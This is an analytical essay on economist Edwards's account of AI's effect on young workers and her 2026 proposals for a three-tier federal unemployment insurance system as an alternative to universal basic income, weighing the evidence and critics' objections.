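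In her account, the trouble began when the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in the spring of 2022. The labor market peaked about three months later and has weakened ever since, with less hiring, fewer openings, slower wage growth and fewer people quitting. It was so strong at the start that the decline has not become a recession. When employers have many applicants, they ask for more, which economists call upskilling. After 2008, employers suddenly required a master's degree or three years of experience for jobs that had never needed them. Young people lose out because an employer can get someone with more education or experience for the same money. Edwards finds it unusual that young workers are suffering before a recession instead of after it. She concluded that weakness in the labor market "would explain almost everything going on with young people", and that AI might explain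 some of it for some of them.

If this account is right and interest rates caused most of the decline in hiring, that decline should have started in 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of that November. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet that fits this timing. They found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but that the trend began in 2022.

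The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. According to HSJ Chronicle's (2026) summary of the November 2025 version, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, after the researchers controlled for other things that might make a firm hire less. There was no such decline among more experienced workers in the same occupations or young people in entry-level jobs with low exposure.

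This pattern is hard to reconcile with "almost everything". If a weak market and rising requirements were the main cause, beginners should be doing worse in all sorts of jobs, including ones a chatbot can't do. Edwards also told Newton that tech companies habitually lay off older workers and hire young ones who know the newest programming language, so ordinary turnover in tech does not explain a decline that hits only the young.

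Most evidence on the workforce as a whole supports Edwards. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasted this with the CEO's warnings of a "white-collar bloodbath". The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in an analysis dated October 14, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Eckhardt and Goldschlag, whose 2025 study Brookings also describes, even found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI.

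Some evidence supports her belief that AI also creates jobs. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes work by Johnston and Makridis (2026), who compared each local industry with the same industry in other states. The oil and gas industry in Texas, for example, relies more on coders and marketers than Oklahoma's does, so it is more exposed to AI. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent higher.

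These findings can all be true. People aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations are a small part of a workforce of 170 million, so a steep fall in their employment would barely change the national figures. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a government survey too small to break the results down finely by both age and exposure, while the Stanford researchers had payroll records. An industry can also grow and add staff while hiring fewer beginners.

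Several economists now describe the situation in similar terms. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026 and wrote that AI might be causing "pockets of disruption" that national data hide. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, published on November 1, Furman (2026), who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, saw very difficult issues in "certain pockets of the labor market", linking to the Stanford lab's August 2026 update. He also worried that "unrealistic denials" of the risks would get in the way of an honest response. IZA World of Labor's *Are graduate jobs disappearing?*, a first look at the class of 2026, is more cautious, finding that the evidence counts against an AI-driven collapse in graduate jobs but doesn't prove AI harmless. Edwards's claim that AI explains "some of it" for "some of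 them" fits these accounts well, but her claim that general weakness explains nearly everything looks too strong.

The jobs report of December 4 did not settle the dispute. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) noted that revisions had taken another 78,000 off the September and October figures. Edwards discussed the report that evening in PBS News' *Economy 'closer to 1920s' than we should be comfortable with, economist warns* (2026). Unemployment still edged down to 4 percent, partly because more people had stopped looking for work. Horsley and Martin (2026) reported in *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* that new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest level in decades.

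Employers are mostly keeping the workers they have and hiring few new ones. Edwards described this pattern in June, and AI would produce the same one if it made new hires unnecessary. The low number of unemployment claims is less reassuring than it sounds, because a graduate who never gets a first job can't file one. Edwards was writing about this gap in the safety net in 2011.

She advises those graduates to expect less of a first job. She told Newton that most people leave theirs and that a slow start "is not going to condemn you to a worse life". Unemployment among young graduates after the Great Recession was more than double the current rate, and those people, now in their late thirties, are working. But in 2023 she told Congress that the insecurity of those years might be one reason Americans were having fewer children, which suggests that a bad start can have lasting effects even on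 people who find work.

### Economic effects and power

In June Edwards also asked what anyone had "tangibly seen in our economy" as a result of chatbots. AI has become much more capable since then. Furman wrote in November that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of 35. But Edwards was asking about AI's actual effects on the economy, which are still uncertain. National employment figures show no clear effect, though Johnston and Makridis's result on output suggests that AI is already helping some industries grow.

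Edwards seems to care less about measuring AI's effects than about who controls how employers use it. She told Platformer that labor's share of national income was at about its 1929 level. She also passed on a pro-union economist's questions about whether a company can use AI to watch its workers, or train a system on someone's work and then fire that person. She thinks it would be hard to write laws for every such case and much easier for a union to bargain over each one. The Economic Policy Institute, her first employer, makes a similar argument in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blaming weak wage growth on policy decisions that favored employers and saying that technology played little part.

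The "doomsdayers" she criticizes on Pitchfork Economics are people who predict mass unemployment. Neither interview covers catastrophic AI risk, such as people losing control of advanced systems, and she does not appear to have taken a public position on it.

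## Her 2026 proposals: a new unemployment system instead of a basic income

Edwards's three Bloomberg columns from the spring of 2026 address three reasons to fear a layoff: running out of money while looking for work, never finding another job, and having to take a much worse one. Newsday ran the first column, in which she promised the next. The Miami Herald ran the second as *Is AI coming for your job?* on May 17 and the third as *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income* on May 20.

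### A national system with three tiers

In the first column, Edwards proposed replacing the 53 programs with one federal system. Workers and employers would both pay the payroll tax, as they do for Social Security. She expects this to raise more money and make workers more aware of the program, which matters because many eligible people never apply. Freelancers and others who aren't on a payroll would pay in and be eligible too.

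She would also end the former employer's role in approving claims. The employer now has to confirm that the worker was not at fault. She told Pitchfork Economics that workers wait a week to apply, and employers then have 21 days to respond and typically use almost all of them. A month can go by before any money arrives, and by then some people have taken another job or assumed they won't get anything.

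Under her system, people who quit or were fired could also claim benefits. (A later copy of Edwards's column correctly drops the statement that fired workers are ineligible today, since states generally disqualify only those fired for misconduct.) She would also abolish experience rating because it gives employers a reason to fight claims. But experience rating has a useful effect that she doesn't discuss. A ski resort that lays off its staff every April pays a higher tax for doing so, and under a flat tax other employers and their workers would cover that cost.

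Her benefits would come in three tiers:

- For the first six to eight weeks, anyone who reports being unemployed gets generous cash, "no questions asked".
- Up to about six months, people get a smaller benefit and meet with an employment counselor.
- After that, they enter a long-term program that combines cash with training or education.

The tiers could last longer when jobs are scarce, or for older workers and those who spent many years with one employer. She also suggests paying some benefits as lump sums, because rent and moving costs aren't weekly expenses. On Optimist Economy, she said the purpose was to separate people who need time to look for a job from people who need a new career.

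To see what would change, suppose three people each earned $800 a week and live in a state that pays half of that for up to 26 weeks. They apply after a week, their employers take the full 21 days, and the state then pays them for the weeks they spent waiting. Edwards gives no benefit levels, so the last column uses invented ones: $600 a week for six weeks, then $300 a week through week 26.

| Time out of work | Lost pay | Present rules | Three tiers, with invented benefit levels |
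|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | $4,000 | $1,600, with no money for the first four weeks | $3,000, starting at once |
| 20 weeks | $16,000 | $7,600, with no money for the first four weeks | $7,800, with counseling after week 6 |
| 52 weeks | $41,600 | $10,400, with no benefits after week 27 | $9,600 by week 26, then the long-term program |

If they had quit, all three would probably get nothing under present rules.

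On these figures, people with the shortest spells of unemployment would gain the most. Edwards says most spells last less than 10 weeks, so much of the extra spending would go to people who were about to find work anyway. That is defensible because they also have bills to pay, and a benefit that falls over time gives people a reason to keep looking. But someone out of work for a year would have received less by week 26 than under present rules. How well the plan serves people whose occupations AI has eliminated therefore depends on its long-term program.

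It isn't clear when that program would begin. In the column it starts after six months, but on Pitchfork Economics she said it was for people who had been looking for work for nine months to a year. If the second tier ended at six months and long-term help began at nine, people would go three months without benefits. She doesn't estimate the total cost. Litan, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, gives costs for a different plan for workers displaced by AI.

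### Would people stop looking for work?

Edwards concedes that any cash benefit gives people some reason to stay unemployed longer. But she argues that benefits also keep people looking for work, while those who give up often move to disability or other programs that cost more. She also says researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that even an extra $600 a week "did not discourage job-taking".

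That is a fair summary of the San Francisco Fed's *Did the $600 Unemployment Supplement Discourage Work?* (2020), which reported "little or no adverse effect on job search". This is because the supplement was temporary and a job usually isn't. Suppose the $800 worker was getting $400 from the state plus the $600, and was offered the old job back with eight weeks of the supplement left. Turning it down would bring in an extra $200 a week, or $1,600 in total. Once the supplement ended, each week without work would cost $400, so four weeks would erase the gain. In the summer of 2020, few people could count on finding another job that fast.

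But *UI Generosity and Job Acceptance* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, Petrosky-Nadeau and Valletta, found "moderate disincentive effects" on job finding. It used monthly survey data on who moved into work, together with estimates of their benefits. The journal version, *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Job Acceptance* (2025), has the same finding and came out before Edwards's column. She should have described the effect as moderate instead of saying there was none.

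In *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?*, Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2021) found a larger effect. In June 2021, 18 states stopped both the federal supplement and the program for people whom regular UI excludes, about three months before they were due to end. Holzer and colleagues compared those states with the rest and found that the flow of unemployed people into jobs rose by about two-thirds. They estimated that if every state had done the same, the national unemployment rate that July and August would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower, with roughly half a million fewer people unemployed. Ending the benefits also reduced by 5 percent the share of households that had no difficulty paying their expenses, so Holzer and colleagues called the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

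The two sets of results are consistent if benefits discourage work more when jobs are easy to find. Few employers were hiring in the spring of 2020, but many were short of staff a year later. This supports Edwards's idea of adjusting the tiers to the labor market, though it also means her generous first tier would discourage work most when jobs are plentiful.

She also argues more broadly that the pandemic brought both the most generous benefits on record and the fastest recovery. One recession can't prove much, especially one with so many temporary layoffs. She suggests that the pandemic can be seen as an experiment in letting anybody claim benefits, though applicants to the special federal program had to certify that they were out of work for a reason related to COVID-19.

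None of this evidence tests the riskiest part of her plan, which is paying people who quit. Someone could leave a job every summer, collect six weeks of generous benefits and go back to work in the fall. Requiring a minimum earnings record or limiting repeat claims would prevent most of this, but her column includes neither.

### Help for people who can't find work

In her second column, Edwards proposed help for people who have looked for work and not found it. They would meet with a counselor and choose the most promising way back to work, which would not have to be a new career.

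Some workers would get money to move to a place with more jobs or more people they know. She also floated a federal home-buying program. On Pitchfork Economics, she explained that the government would buy and sell a worker's house at cost, sparing the worker the usual fees. This could work in a healthy market, but in a town that has just lost its main employer, the house may be worth much less than the owner paid. The government would then have to absorb the loss or pass it on to the worker.

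Others would get a small investment and mentoring to start a business. She is more skeptical of training, at least as the US usually does it. Training is expensive, so programs tend to be short and lead to poor jobs, and people have no income while they attend. She doubts that someone who has worked in an office for 15 years wants an eight-week forklift course, but that person might consider teaching or nursing, which have worker shortages. Her model is the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War. Colleges taught them year-round so they could finish a four-year degree in about two and a half years.

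People could also choose a public job instead of benefits. She calls this a "job option" rather than a job guarantee because it would be only for people it suits. The work could be local, and she thinks many cities would find useful community development work for 20 people.

Edwards offers little evidence that her proposals would get people hired. She acknowledges this as the main objection and answers that it is "hardly a reason not to try". That is the weakest argument in the three columns, because a worker whose moving grant doesn't lead to a job might have been better off spending the money on rent.

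Her argument about health insurance is much stronger. She calls insurance the main obstacle to a long-term program, because people who lose a job often lose their coverage too. A federal law, COBRA, lets many of them keep their old plan, but they must pay the employer's share as well as their own. She would enroll people in Medicaid, the public program for those with low incomes, when they apply for unemployment benefits.

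Edwards gets one detail wrong when she writes that unemployed workers would otherwise have to spend their savings, including retirement savings, to qualify for Medicaid. That applies to some elderly and disabled people, but since 2014 eligibility for most working-age adults has depended on income alone. Unemployed workers are more likely to be ineligible because a spouse is working, because their UI benefits count as income, or because their state never expanded the program. Automatic enrollment would fix all three problems.

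### Critics, allies and a bill in Congress

Congress now has a bill on part of this agenda. Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23, 2026, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The bill would set federal minimum standards for benefits, cover more kinds of workers, and allow benefits to last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* also ties the longer benefits to a jump in the jobless rate.

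That condition suits a recession better than the slow, scattered job loss Edwards expects from AI. With unemployment at 4 percent, a claims processor whose occupation is disappearing would not come close to qualifying for 52 weeks of benefits. Her third tier depends on how long a person has been out of work, so it would help the claims processor even in a boom.

Critics have written about plans like hers rather than about her columns. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, said Wyden's proposal to revive a pandemic program for people outside regular unemployment insurance was a "perfect recipe for fraud". AEI also accused Democrats of using fear of AI to create more programs without asking whether the existing ones need reform. The cost complaint applies only partly to Edwards, because she wants to replace the old system, but she can't answer it without a budget.

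The fraud objection applies more directly to her proposal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated pandemic unemployment fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion. A first tier that pays anyone who claims to be unemployed would attract the same kind of fraud. But even without the employer's veto, a national system could confirm a claimant's identity and past earnings from payroll tax records, without asking the employer whose fault the job loss was. Freelancers would be harder to check, and they are among the people she most wants to add.

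Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that such safety nets have failed before and could "idle millions of workers". They group unemployment aid and training with a guaranteed minimum income. Their objection applies less to Edwards's plan than to a guaranteed income, because her benefit shrinks after two months and comes with counseling. The 2021 results give some basis for the worry about idleness, but an effect of 0.3 percentage points on unemployment amounts to far fewer than millions of workers.

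Support comes from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), an advocacy group for workers. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* points out that bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements to UI since 1980, while many states have cut benefits since the Great Recession. It adds that each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity, an effect that is probably larger in a recession than when the economy is near capacity. NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) warns against adding a new system on top of the old one, as Congress did in the pandemic, a mistake that Edwards's national UI system would avoid.

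The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise calls for helping people who lose a job "for any reason", so that nobody has to prove AI caused the loss. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that sweeping job losses would require policies beyond unemployment insurance. Edwards wrote a second and a third column for the same reason.

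### Making the fall shorter

Even a good unemployment system can't ensure that a worker's next job is as good as the last one. In her third column, Edwards argued that people fear AI partly because the jobs below theirs are so bad. The top 10 percent of workers earn about $250,000 a year on average and everyone else about $45,000, a ratio of almost 6 to 1, up from 3 to 1 in 1950. Lower-paid jobs also come with fewer benefits and less predictable income. Among households with less than $25,000 a year, 42 percent say their income differs from month to month.

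She would raise wages and guarantee sick days, paid family leave and free child care. She would also make it easier to form unions and encourage sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry instead of one company at a time. She would enroll all Americans in Medicaid by default. She notes that 34 states or territories already have a minimum wage above the federal one and 19 states require paid sick days, and that all of them "continue to have economies". This shows only that the rules are workable, not how they affect jobs or prices.

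### Why not just give people money?

Edwards contrasts this program with universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. Her main objection is that cash leaves market failures in place. She told Platformer that child care costs $24,000 a year, so a parent who gets $20,000 still can't cover it, let alone health insurance. Rich people can pay to avoid such a problem, but the shortage remains. She also suspects that some supporters in the tech industry see UBI as a reason to abolish Medicaid and food stamps.

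This is a good argument against replacing public services with cash, but a weaker one against cash itself. Free child care does nothing for a laid-off 55-year-old who is behind on the rent, and the first tier of her own plan also pays cash with no conditions. Cost is a bigger problem for UBI. Paying $10,000 a year to each of roughly 260 million adults would cost $2.6 trillion, while she puts the cost of Social Security at about $1.6 trillion. Most of the UBI money would go to people who still had jobs.

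She also objects to a government listening only to a former employer about what a worker can still do. She is responding to Sam Altman, whom she quotes as having written that AI will make millions of people unemployable and that the government "will just have to give these people money". Her column doesn't name the essay or say when Altman wrote it. Her objection is a strong reply to Altman's reasoning, but it doesn't count against UBI as a policy, because a payment to everyone requires no judgment about who is employable. UBI also gives former employers less say than the present UI system does.

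Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that Altman no longer believes in UBI as much as he did and now favors "collective ownership" of something like company shares or computing power. Shares would at least come closer to addressing Edwards's concern with power, particularly if they carried votes. Weeks warns that private schemes of this kind could make people depend on corporations, and Edwards would presumably agree.

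She takes the older case for UBI more seriously. She traces it to the civil rights leaders Martin Luther King Jr., Bayard Rustin and A. Philip Randolph, who wanted a guaranteed minimum income so that workers could afford to refuse bad jobs. The best American test of that idea comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman backed. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month.

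In the results published in 2024, people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, so they kept most of the gain from $12,000 a year in cash. The reduction in work was modest, but the researchers found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs. This is evidence against the theory that cash gives workers more bargaining power, and it supports Edwards's preference for changing the jobs directly. The trial is less informative about AI, because few of the recipients were professionals whose occupation had just disappeared. A trial with 1,000 recipients also cannot show what would happen to wages if everyone could afford to turn down bad work.

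Supporters of guaranteed income drew a different conclusion. In a commentary for Fortune (2024), they rejected OpenResearch's call for more studies and asked for immediate investment in both unconditional cash and essential services. The Economic Security Project has long promoted guaranteed income, and its *Five places to start on the AI transition* (2026) calls for updating the systems people already rely on and for "no-regret ideas" that would help regardless of AI's effects. Edwards could accept much of that, as she mainly disagrees with people who offer cash as a substitute for everything else.

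### Who should pay

Newton asked whether AI companies owe anything to the workers they displace. Edwards said no, because she doesn't want economic policy to depend on those companies. If the government makes companies pay for one specific thing, she expects them to find a way out of it. She would rather use antitrust law, the corporate income tax, the estate tax and unions. She thinks these all worked well until the people they constrained weakened them.

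Her claim that these companies are "all monopolies or close to it" is too strong for AI, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers. Breaking them up also wouldn't pay for anyone's benefits. General taxes are a better answer because they raise money from whoever profits, and nobody has to prove which company's software eliminated which worker's job. But they can be slow to raise money, because a company that is losing money or investing heavily may owe little corporate income tax for years, and the estate tax collects nothing until the owner dies. Edwards would also change the "step-up" rule, which exempts an asset's gain in value during its owner's lifetime from income tax if the owner leaves it to heirs.

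She told Pitchfork Economics that the harder problem is the tax code's 271 deductions, credits and other breaks. She puts their cost at $2.3 trillion a year, and each has people who will fight to keep it. A higher minimum wage and paid sick days wouldn't have to wait for cuts to those breaks, since they need little federal money. A payroll tax could fund much of the new unemployment system. Universal child care and a larger Medicaid program probably would have to wait for the cuts.
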